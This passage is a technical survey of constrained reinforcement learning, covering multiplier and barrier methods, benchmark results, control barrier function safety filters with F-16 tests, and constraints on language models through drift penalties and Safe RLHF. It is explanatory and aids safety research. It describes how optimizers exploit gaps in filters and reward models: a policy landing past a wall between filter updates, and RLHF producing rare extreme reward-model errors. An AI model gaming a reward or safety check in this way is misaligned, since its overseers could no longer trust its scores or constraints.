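The experiments varied the multiplier's learning rate, K_I, over a wide range, with and without the proportional term. Without it, low rates gave large, slow swings in cost. High rates removed the swings but lowered the return, because the multiplier jumped between its extremes and left the policy little chance to learn the task. With a proportional coefficient, K_P, of 0.25 or 1, the cost was steady and returns stayed high over most of the range. In all four environments tested this way, the proportional term reduced total violations during training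 whenever K_I was below 0.1. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding a derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

In a second experiment, Stooke and colleagues varied the size of the rewards. If every reward becomes ten times larger, λ* does too, and a controller with unchanged settings responds as though those settings were ten times weaker. To correct for this, they multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. Training then went almost identically with rewards at a tenth, one and ten times their normal size. But they rescaled the rewards from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the multiplier would respond if a policy suddenly found a much more rewarding behavior.

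### Twelve methods on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison of these families at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained policies with 12 methods, including their own, on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the five locomotion tasks, a simulated body such as Humanoid or Ant had to move forward without going too fast. In the other four, a point-like robot or a car had to reach goals or press buttons without entering unsafe areas. The limit on average cost was 25 per episode. They ran each method five times on each task, for 10 million steps per run. The table shows six of the methods.

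| Method | Tasks with a final cost above 25 | Highest final cost | Return on Ant | Return on PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 0 | 24.5 | 3,232 | 23.8 |
| EPO | 1 | 25.2 | 2,755 | 20.2 |
| C-TRPO (trust region with a barrier) | 3 | 34.8 | 3,043 | 19.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 30.5 | 3,134 | 21.8 |
| PPO with PID control | 4 | 32.7 | 3,190 | 6.4 |
| IPO | 8 | 34.7 | 3,124 | 23.4 |

IPO, whose barrier in theory imposes an infinite penalty for crossing the limit, had the worst record in the table. It met the limit only on HalfCheetah, and its average cost on Humanoid was 30.4. It didn't gain much by exceeding the limit, since its return was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on seven of the nine tasks. On Hopper, its return was only 186, compared with 607 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1,692 for CSPO, while its cost was 27.1.

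EPO exceeded the cost limit only once, by 0.2. The tradeoff was a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks and than CSPO on eight. On the five locomotion tasks, its cost was between 11 and 19, well below the limit.

These violations are small compared with those of unconstrained training. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the library's own benchmark, gives unconstrained PPO an average cost of 960 on Humanoid. IPO's 30.4 is about 97% lower. The barrier brought the policy's cost much closer to the limit but did not keep it within the limit.

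IPO's settings may explain part of its poor results. Belouadah and colleagues ran it with the same penalty factor on every task, whereas its inventors recommend searching for a value of t that suits the task. Belouadah and colleagues gave their own method one value of α for locomotion and another for navigation. They also tried setting α automatically from the size of the violation, which kept costs similar but didn't reliably improve the reward. Their averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so one very unsafe run in five would barely affect them.

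The researchers also measured how many epochs (rounds of 20,000 steps) each multiplier-based method took to get back under the limit after a violation. On PointGoal, the average was 7.1 epochs for PPO-Lagrangian, 6.5 with PID control and 3.1 for CSPO. On HalfCheetah, the same methods averaged 26.3, 9.3 and 8.2. An augmented Lagrangian method called APPO averaged 3.2 on HalfCheetah and also recovered faster than CSPO on two other tasks. APPO and CSPO both add a quadratic penalty to a multiplier, so these results support the earlier advice to damp a multiplier, whichever form the damping takes.

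PID control recovered faster than the plain multiplier on seven of the nine tasks, but it also had more violations on seven of the nine. If a method holds the true cost exactly at the limit of 25, noise will push the measured cost above 25 about half the time. Frequent, brief violations can therefore indicate tight control. They still count as violations, so a designer who wants fewer of them has to aim below the real limit.

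### Why the barrier leaks

A barrier penalty is guaranteed to keep a policy within its limit only if the constrained quantity is known exactly, training starts inside the limit, and the steps are small. Reinforcement learning usually meets none of these conditions.

An epoch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7. A policy with a true cost of 20 will then appear to exceed a limit of 25 in about 23% of epochs. A steeper barrier makes this more frequent because the policy settles closer to the limit. The slack between the true cost and the limit at the balance point is 1/(tλ*). With λ* = 0.1 and t = 10, the slack is 1, and the measured cost exceeds the limit in about 44% of epochs. Keeping the true cost two standard errors below the limit would require lowering t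 to about 0.75, which raises the reward given up from 0.1 to about 1.3.

Software implementations differ in how they handle an apparent violation. OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms* gives a version of IPO that divides the cost term by the remaining slack plus a tiny constant. When the measured cost is above the limit, this term has the wrong sign, like the barrier's slope in the speed example, so a programmer has to override it, for example by substituting a fixed maximum weight. With that substitution, the barrier becomes a linear penalty whenever the measured cost is above the limit, and a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

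An untrained policy often can't start inside the limit, because it behaves at random. Stooke and colleagues raised this objection to barriers, and IPO's experiments illustrate it. A random policy in the apple task hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, and the limit in the main experiment was 0.1. Training therefore began where the logarithm is undefined, a case the published procedure doesn't cover.

The policy updates are also large relative to the slack. The program can only measure the average cost by running the policy, so the barrier's weight is usually based on the policy that collected the batch. With a limit of 25, t = 1 and a measured cost of 20, the weight is 0.2. It should rise to 1 by the time the cost reaches 24, but if the program keeps it at 0.2 for the whole round of updates, the cost can go from 20 to 26 without the weight increasing. In this form, a barrier is a multiplier that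 reacts one batch late. Unlike a learned multiplier, it doesn't get stronger over a long series of violations.

### Repairing the barrier

One fix is to move the barrier. If the current policy has a cost of 80 and the real limit is 25, the designer can place the barrier slightly above 80 and lower it as the policy improves. Engineers who trained legged robots in 2023 adjusted their thresholds this way. The logarithm then always has a value, but the real limit isn't enforced until the barrier reaches it.

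Another method, Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization (2026), applies the barrier only when the policy comes close to the limit, so that it doesn't distort learning elsewhere. It shares the abbreviation PCPO with the older projection method.

A barrier usually biases the result because it keeps pushing the policy away from the limit even after training has converged. C-TRPO instead puts the barrier into the trust region. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* describes this as a barrier that recedes adaptively.

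According to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), the method uses only trust regions that lie strictly inside the limit. It measures the barrier relative to the current policy, so it penalizes moving closer to the limit but not staying in place near it. With a logarithmic barrier, a step that uses up half of the remaining slack incurs a penalty of 0.19 whether the slack is 0.1 or 0.01. The policy can therefore get as close to the limit as the reward justifies, in steps that shrink as the slack does.

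In the 2026 comparison, C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five locomotion tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 34.8 on CarButton. Removing the bias doesn't make the cost estimates less noisy, and a trust region calculated from a wrong estimate can include unsafe policies.

### How reliable are tuned multipliers?

Multipliers did fairly well in these comparisons, but they have weaknesses too. Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using about 57,000 hours of processor time. They first trained policies with 25 different fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the return against the cost. For each task, they then picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits and compared it with a plain learned multiplier and with PID control. They ran each combination ten times, for 35 million steps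 per run.

| Method | Settings with an average cost above the limit (of 16) | Largest excess relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learned multiplier | 4 | 27.8 with a limit of 25 |
| PID control | 7 | 27.5 with a limit of 10 |
| Best fixed multiplier | 7 | 506 with a limit of 400 |

The fixed multiplier failed nearly half the time, even though finding it took 250 runs per task. The reason may be the shape of the curve of return against cost, whose slope, λ*, is the extra return for each additional unit of permitted cost. On PointButton, the curve is close to a straight line, so almost every level of cost scores about the same under a single multiplier, as every speed did with w = 1 in the speed example. With a limit of 25 on that task, the chosen multiplier gave an average cost of 14. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again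 after that, so knowing the right multiplier for one limit is little help in finding it for another.

PID control did worse here than Stooke and colleagues' results would suggest, but the settings were very different. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. At that K_P, an excess cost of 10 adds only 0.001 to the weight through the proportional term, compared with 2.5 or 10 at the strengths that damped the oscillations in Safety Gym. Their plain multiplier had a learning rate of 0.035, 350 times their K_I. The experiment shows that a weak PID controller can do worse than a responsive plain multiplier. It doesn't test whether stronger damping would have helped, and the researchers acknowledge trying only one configuration.

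Individual runs often differed widely from these averages. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 410 with a standard deviation of 319. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. For the plain multiplier, a margin of about 10% would probably have brought the average costs within the limit in all 16 settings. Protecting against individual bad runs would require a much wider margin or a test of each trained policy before use.

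They also found that no method was best throughout, because the ranking changed between tasks and between limits on the same task. A benchmark with a single limit of 25 can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is. Results also vary between implementations. In OmniSafe's benchmark, PID control had a return of 8.4 on the easier PointGoal task with PPO and 19.2 with TRPO.

### Ending the episode at the limit

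In OmniSafe's benchmark of 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was above the limit on 6 tasks, CPO's on 8 and P3O's on 10. P3O's average on Humanoid was 126 with a standard deviation of 194, so its hinge penalty apparently kept the cost within the limit in some runs and let it go far above in others. Only early termination, which ends the episode when the accumulated cost reaches the limit, stayed within the limit on every task, with both PPO and TRPO.

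The method doesn't need a steep penalty, because a policy that uses up its allowance loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. Combined with PPO, it had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks but a lower return on five of the six locomotion tasks.

On five of the navigation tasks, however, its average cost was exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero, so every episode must have run until the cutoff stopped it. These policies had not learned to keep their cost below the limit and would presumably have exceeded it without this external cutoff. A cutoff works for a robot that can safely stop in the middle of a task, but a vehicle at speed or a walking robot in mid-stride needs an intervention that keeps it moving safely.

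## Filtering actions at run time with control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually while the system keeps moving, instead of cutting the episode short. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a limit d on a quantity g, the simplest choice is h = d − g, the same gap that appears inside a logarithmic barrier. The filter allows h to fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value:

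dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α (unrelated to the hinge weight α) determines how late the filter intervenes.

Suppose a robot moves along a line toward a wall at position 10, and its controller chooses the speed u directly. The barrier function is h = 10 − p, where p is the robot's position. It falls at rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − p). With α = 1, the highest permitted speed at p = 8 is 2, so the filter reduces a request for 5 to 2. If the controller keeps requesting 5, the permitted speed falls to 1 at p = 9 and 0.1 at p = 9.9, so the robot keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it.

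### Why the system stays in the safe set

The proof takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt), where t is time, and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, states the theorem more generally, replacing αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. The theorem requires the controller to vary smoothly enough for the equations of motion to have a unique solution, and the slope of h to be nonzero on the boundary.

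The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set if h never falls at the boundary. A filter based on this alone would let the robot travel at full speed to p = 10, where it would have to stop instantly. Researchers in the 2000s used a stricter condition, under which h could not fall anywhere, to prove that finished systems were safe. As a filter, that condition would stop the robot from approaching the wall at all. The newer condition lies between the two and loses little generality. According to the survey, if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded safe set, h satisfies the general form of the condition there.

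### Changing the action as little as possible

In many physical systems, the action affects the rate of change of h linearly, so that dh/dt = q + b·u. Here q is the rate at which h would change with zero action, and b gives the effect of each component of the action u. The filter then solves a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance subject to linear constraints:

minimize ‖u − u_req‖² subject to q + b·u ≥ −αh

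where u_req is the requested action. With a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution has a closed form. If the request satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter outputs

u = u_req − (q + b·u_req + αh) b/‖b‖²

In the wall example, q = 0, b = −1 and αh = 2, so the bracket equals −3 for a request of 5, and the filter subtracts 3.

The correction acts only in the direction of b. If the robot can also move sideways and requests a velocity of (5, 3), the filter returns (2, 3). The sideways motion is unchanged, whereas a steep barrier in the training objective can slow the learning of everything else. The permitted speed also doesn't depend on how much reward lies beyond the wall. A request for 5,000 becomes 2, just as a request for 5 does, so the designer doesn't have to estimate the multiplier λ* or worry that the reward will come to exceed a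 penalty.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, added a task goal to the same program through a second function, V, which measures how far the system is from that goal. The program must satisfy the safety condition but may relax the requirement that V fall. In their simulation of cruise control, a car had a target speed of 22 meters per second and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. It held the target speed while the road was clear, then slowed to match the slower car ahead.

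### From infinite barriers to zero crossings

The first version of this method, from 2014, used a barrier that rises to infinity at the boundary, like the barriers used in optimization. One choice was B = 1/h, with the condition that B grow no faster than γ/B for some constant γ. For the robot, this means u ≤ γh³. With γ = 1, the maximum speed is 0.125 at a distance of 0.5 from the wall and 0.001 at a distance of 0.1. Researchers call a function like B a reciprocal barrier, and call h a zeroing barrier because it falls to zero at the boundary.

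Both kinds of barrier keep an ideal system inside the safe set, but they differ once a disturbance pushes the system outside it. Suppose a gust moves the robot to p = 10.1. A reciprocal barrier is defined only inside the set, so the theory doesn't specify what the filter should do at that position. The zeroing barrier equals −0.1, and with α = 1 its condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0.1. The filter therefore moves the robot back toward the set at a speed of at least 0.1, and the violation shrinks exponentially.

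In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) attribute the advantage of zeroing barriers to there being "two sides of zero" but only "one side of infinity". They add that if a disturbance makes the reciprocal condition impossible to satisfy, the required action grows without bound. With a zeroing barrier, the system can cross the boundary while the action remains finite. Ames and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, generally prefer zeroing barriers but still consider reciprocal ones more suitable for some applications. Real systems sometimes cross the limit, so a useful constraint has to work beyond it. For this reason, control theorists mostly gave up infinitely steep barriers, and researchers extended the logarithmic barrier past its limit in training.

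### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem rests on several assumptions. The filter needs accurate information about the current state, because a position sensor that reads 0.1 too low lets the robot stop at 10.1. It also needs a correct model of how actions change h. The system must start inside the safe set, and at every state in that set, some available action must satisfy the condition. The filter must also act continuously.

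A digital filter fails the last requirement because it recalculates at intervals and holds its output in between. Over an interval Δt, the highest permitted speed carries the robot a distance of αhΔt, which leaves a gap of (1 − αΔt)h. The robot crosses the wall if αΔt exceeds 1. With α = 10 and Δt = 0.2, the filter allows a speed of 4 at p = 9.6, and the robot lands at 10.4. The filter then sends it back to 9.6, and the cycle repeats as long as the controller requests 4 or more. This is the same overshoot as in gradient descent on a steep barrier, with α in place of the curvature and Δt in place of the learning rate.

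An optimizer could exploit this gap. At p = 8 the same filter permits a speed of 20, so a policy able to move that fast would land at 12. If the reward were higher beyond the wall, training would favor moving fast from a distance over approaching the wall slowly.

The designer can fix this by keeping α at or below 1/Δt, which is 5 here, or by imposing the condition on the next state, so that h keeps at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites several versions for controllers that update at intervals. Fast hardware also helps. Ames and colleagues (2016) mention related quadratic programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and scale-model cars. At 200 updates per second, the robot in the example could use an α of up to 200.

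### Limited brakes and delayed effects

The robot in the example can change its speed instantly, but a real vehicle needs distance to stop. A vehicle moving at a speed of 4 with a maximum deceleration of 2 needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 units. If it is at p = 7, then h = 10 − p is still 3, but the vehicle will hit the wall at a speed of 2 even under full braking. So 10 − p is not a valid control barrier function for this vehicle.

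Subtracting the stopping distance from the barrier function fixes this problem. For a vehicle moving toward the wall at speed v, the new function is h = 10 − p − v²/4. At a speed of 4, it reaches zero at p = 6, where full braking has to begin. Ames and colleagues used the same construction to keep a car within 0.9 meters of the center of its lane with limited sideways acceleration. Their first cruise control simulation had no limit on force, and the car exceeded typical comfort limits when it accelerated and braked. They then derived two barrier functions that respect such limits, the simpler of which rules out more states than necessary.

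A second problem arises when the controller sets acceleration instead of speed. The rate of change of 10 − p is then −v, which the current action can't affect. The 2019 survey's solution is to apply the condition twice. The designer defines h₁ = dh/dt + α₁h and requires dh₁/dt ≥ −α₂h₁. This keeps h₁ nonnegative, which in turn keeps h nonnegative. For the wall, the resulting limit is

acceleration ≤ α₁α₂(10 − p) − (α₁ + α₂)v

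The guarantee now applies only if h₁ also starts at zero or above, which means v ≤ α₁(10 − p). A vehicle at p = 8 with a speed of 3 therefore needs an α₁ of at least 1.5. With both constants at 1.5, the filter requires a deceleration of 4.5, which is more than the brakes can deliver. No other choice of constants would let this vehicle stop in time, because stopping from a speed of 3 takes 2.25 units of distance and only 2 remain.

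High-order constraints of this kind are common in robotics because motors produce forces, while the limits are on positions. Ames and colleagues show a simulated robot walking across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimeters would cause a fall. Two barrier functions keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, which guides it onto the next stone.

### Backup maneuvers and the F-16 tests

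For an aircraft, there may be no simple formula for the equivalent of a stopping distance. The filter can instead simulate a fixed emergency maneuver from the current state. It counts the state as safe if the maneuver would stay within every limit and end somewhere the system can remain safe. From any state counted as safe, a safe action always exists, because the system can carry out the maneuver. The filter may reject some safe states, since a different maneuver might work where this one fails.

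Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed such a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Its backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The filter did not solve a quadratic program. It blended two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

In this formula, λ is a blending weight, not a Lagrange multiplier, and h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated maneuver. At h = 0, the backup has full control. A larger constant β makes the handover steeper. At h = 0.5, the backup's share of control is 61% for β = 1 and under 1% for β = 10. The proof holds for any positive β, but a steep handover leaves the aircraft less time to respond.

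In September 2024, pilots tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position in 14 flight test scenarios. In one, the permitted altitude was 18,700 to 22,700 feet. A pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within the range. The researchers report success in all 14 scenarios, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g. For this limit, the filter only capped the command. In the model, a cap would prevent any overshoot, but the real aircraft responded with a lag.

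These tests are unusually relevant to optimization pressure because a pilot can watch how the filter responds and try something else. But there were only 14 tests. If they had been independent random trials, observing no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at the 95% confidence level. The pilots also attacked only through the controls and did not tamper with the sensors or the software.

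### When the model is wrong

Suppose an unmodeled wind pushes the robot toward the wall at 0.5. With α = 1, the filter permits a commanded speed equal to h, so the robot stops only when h is −0.5, at p = 10.5. With α = 10, it stops at p = 10.05. The violation equals the wind speed divided by α.

Xu and colleagues found the same relationship when they simulated cruise control on hills that the filter didn't know about. For slopes of up to 10% and α = 5, they calculated that the car would come at most 0.353 meters closer than the required distance, and the simulation stayed just within this bound. The bound is less than 1% of the required distance, which is about 40 meters at 22 meters per second. Raising α from 1 to 10 reduced the violation but made the car brake harder. A large α lets a system approach the limit faster and corrects violations more strongly, but requires powerful brakes and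 frequent updates.

If the designer knows that the wind never exceeds 0.5, the filter can require u ≤ αh − 0.5. The robot then never crosses the wall, but when there is no wind and α = 1, it stops at 9.5. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes robust methods like this one, adaptive methods for uncertainty in the model itself, and probabilistic methods for random disturbances.

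Their own method replaces h with the estimated probability of remaining safe over a fixed number of future steps. The filter limits how fast this probability may fall toward a chosen minimum, such as 99%. They proved that if the probability starts above the minimum, its expected value stays above it, and they tested the method in simulations of lane keeping on slippery roads with unknown friction. The guarantee depends on the friction estimate and covers only a limited window, so small risks can add up over many windows. A worst-case bound is safer than a probability when an opponent chooses the disturbance.

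### Conflicting constraints and false resting points

Two barrier functions can each be valid even though no action satisfies both constraints. Suppose the wall is 1 unit ahead of the robot, and a vehicle 1 unit behind is approaching at a speed of 3. With α = 1, the wall constraint limits the robot's speed to u ≤ 1. The gap behind shrinks at a rate of 3 − u, which also can't exceed 1, so the vehicle constraint requires u ≥ 2. Raising α to 1.5 allows a speed of 1.5 for an instant, but the conflict returns as the gaps shrink. The filter has to avoid such states in advance.

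Singletary and colleagues combined several limits into a single constraint by taking the smallest of their h values. This doesn't guarantee that a safe action exists, but the backup maneuver does, as long as it satisfies all the limits at once. The problem remains in other designs, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists the feasibility of the quadratic program and deadlock as open problems for filters in reinforcement learning.

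Deadlock means that the system is safe but stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that a single round obstacle can cause it. In the paper's example, a robot heads for (0, 0), and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centered at (0, 3) is in the way. V = 3x² + ½y² measures the remaining distance to the goal, with sideways distance x counting for more than y. Robots that start above the obstacle can come to rest at its top, (0, 4.5), although they could drive around it.

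The robot comes to rest at the top of the obstacle because V is about 10.1 there and rises to about 12.2 along the edge before falling on the way to the goal. The quadratic program optimizes only for the current instant, so it never raises V temporarily to get around the obstacle. If V weighted both directions equally, it would fall along the edge as soon as the robot was slightly off center, and the robot would slide around. In general, such a resting point is stable if V curves more sharply there than the obstacle does.

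Reis and colleagues added a constraint that rotates V when the robot is near the obstacle. In their simulations, every robot then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the resting points for a broader class of systems and proposes another modified program. These points don't violate the barrier constraint, but a designer under pressure to finish the task may be tempted to loosen the filter because of them.

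### Training a policy behind a filter

A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it, as the navigation policies depended on early termination. At p = 8 with α = 1, requests of 2, 5 and 500 all produce a speed of 2 and receive the same reward. Unless the reward includes a safety term, training in this example doesn't teach the policy to request 2 rather than 500. If someone removed the filter, the policy could drive into the wall at full speed.

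A small penalty on the difference between the requested and filtered actions can correct this. In the wall example, requesting more than 2 brings no extra reward because the filter blocks it, so any positive penalty makes 2 the better request. Without a filter, a hinge penalty would have to exceed λ*, but this penalty doesn't have to because there is no extra task reward to outweigh.

*CBF-RL* (2025) combines the two methods by filtering a policy's actions during training and adding a reward for safety. It argues that a policy trained with only a filter may never learn the constraint. A safety reward alone doesn't prevent unsafe actions during training, and the result is often sensitive to the penalty weights. A humanoid robot trained with the combined method climbed stairs without a filter at run time. Without the filter, the robot doesn't have to solve an optimization problem at every control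 step, but it loses the filter's formal safety guarantee. It relies instead on learned behavior, whose safety in new situations has to be tested.

Keeping the filter also has a drawback, because it needs a model of the system. According to Kushwaha and Biron, research on safe reinforcement learning with control barrier functions has shifted since 2017 from methods that use such a model to methods that don't. They say the main obstacle to wider use is systems that have many variables or whose states sensors only partly reveal. A designer can learn the missing model from data, but errors in the learned model then cause violations, as the wind does in the wall example.

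### Learning a barrier function and proving it valid

Finding h is easy when the constraint is a wall, but it is hard for a robot with many joints. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial h and prove that it has the required properties by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. The 2019 survey describes uses of this technique for cruise control and lane keeping. For other systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as h, using a loss that penalizes violations of the barrier conditions at sampled states. A low loss doesn't prove that the conditions hold everywhere, because they may fail at states that weren't sampled, and an optimizer that explores widely may reach those states.

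According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025), the proof must establish that the network's output is negative at every unsafe state and that, wherever the output is zero or positive, some available action satisfies the condition on dh/dt. Earlier methods often checked these requirements with general-purpose logic solvers, which become too slow as networks grow.

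Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into small regions. In each region, they calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the system's motion. If the conditions hold in the worst case these bounds allow, they hold throughout the region. If not, the program splits the region and tries again. The method never accepts an invalid barrier function, though it may fail to confirm a valid one. It verified larger networks than the logic solvers could handle.

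The number of variables remains a problem. Dividing each variable's range into 20 intervals produces 8,000 regions for three variables, but 25.6 billion for the eight in the F-16 model. Splitting regions only where necessary reduces the total, though it may still grow quickly as variables are added.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) merge training and verification in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. The usual procedure trains a candidate certificate, tries to verify it, and trains again if verification fails. Their loss function covers whole sets of states instead of individual points, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. They report that the method scales well as the number of variables increases. The resulting barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state, but it doesn't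 correct actions as a filter does.

All these proofs are about the equations that describe the system, so they hold for the real system only as far as those equations are accurate. In the F-16 tests, the equations implied that capping the command would keep the g-force within its limits, and a correct proof based on them would have had the same conclusion.

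## Constraining language models

A safety filter for a robot needs a measurement of the robot's state and a prediction of how the robot will respond to a command. For a language model, the prediction is easy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The measurement is harder, because no instrument registers how harmful a text is. Designers instead train a second model to score text and set a limit on the score. The barrier function h is therefore a learned model, and its errors vary from one text to the next.

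Some methods change the numbers a language model computes before it produces a token. *DNAlign* (2026), for example, treats the model's internal memory of the context as the state and adds a control signal to it. The network then determines the state's dynamics, and a designer can only approximate them.

### A penalty on drift from the starting model

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines the score from a reward model with a fixed penalty on drift:

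maximize E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the penalty's weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over π's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π₀. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

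The best policy for a given β multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier three-output example, the worst output was rare but had the highest reward. With β = 0.03, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86, because the best output goes from 49% to 92% of responses and the worst only from 2% to 7%. With β = 0.004, the worst output makes up 86% of responses and average acceptability falls to 0.47. A designer who notices the problem can fix it by raising β.

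### When rare errors are very large

Kwa and colleagues proved that for some reward models no β is large enough. They write the reward as V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. This happens if X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the starting model has a 1/t³ chance of writing a response with a reward above t, and an optimizer raises that chance to 1/t while keeping everything else in proportion. The table compares this heavy tail with a light one, where the original chance is e^(−t).

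| Threshold t | Heavy tail: gain in average reward | Heavy tail: drift | Light tail: gain in average reward | Light tail: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The drift is roughly the new frequency of the extreme responses times the logarithm of how much more common they have become. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows slowly, so the drift shrinks toward zero as the responses become rarer, while the gain stays the same, whereas with the light tail the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the drift stays near 1.

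A heavier penalty doesn't solve this, because it just favors rarer and more extreme errors. With β = 100, boosting rewards above 100 incurs a penalty of 8.2, which outweighs the gain, but boosting rewards above 10,000 incurs a penalty of only 0.17. The optimizer can also make the gain arbitrarily large by raising the chance of a reward above t to c/t with a larger c. If V is light-tailed, true quality stays near its starting level, because almost all responses are the same as before.

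The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both grow, in which case quality might improve too. The failure also requires a reward that can reach extreme values, so clipping each score to a fixed range prevents it. Clipping can distort the goal, however. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

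Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and neither clearly met the condition. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring texts also found none that an optimizer could use. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a drift of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out others that an optimizer could use.

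Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that quality grows without limit as β shrinks if quality has no upper bound, both quality and error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence probably fails in practice, since earlier experiments found that quality eventually declines under strong optimization. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for ordinary responses. The highest rewards then go to ordinary responses, so optimization ends with no improvement. They conclude that the drift penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

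Another option is to limit the reward score itself. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) trained with several reward models at once and used learned multipliers to stop each score from rising past the point where it ceased to track quality. This makes sense if errors grow gradually with the score, but a limit on the average score could backfire if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which the benefit of a higher average levels off. Once it does, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing drift, and the way to get a high average with almost no drift is to produce rare, extreme errors.

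### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

With a single reward model, a very helpful answer to a dangerous question can outscore a refusal. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two models instead and turned harm into a constraint:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is the prompt, y is the response, R scores helpfulness and C scores harmfulness. A learned multiplier enforces the limit, and the drift penalty remains.

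Crowdworkers labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model learned from the labels and the comparisons, so that zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe and larger scores mean worse harm. When the researchers used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

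Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost C of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. With a limit of zero on the average, nine refusals with a cost of −2 each can offset one dangerous answer with a cost of 10.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and ran the whole procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings imply that people would find the final model's response more helpful than the original's about 89% of the time, and less harmful about 80% of the time.

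The 2.45% figure is more convincing because crowdworkers, not the cost model, judged which responses were harmful. The final round's cost model classified only about 86% of test responses correctly. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports an earlier experiment of this kind, in which scores from a cost model fell after training. That is weaker evidence, because training against a scorer can lower its scores without reducing harm.

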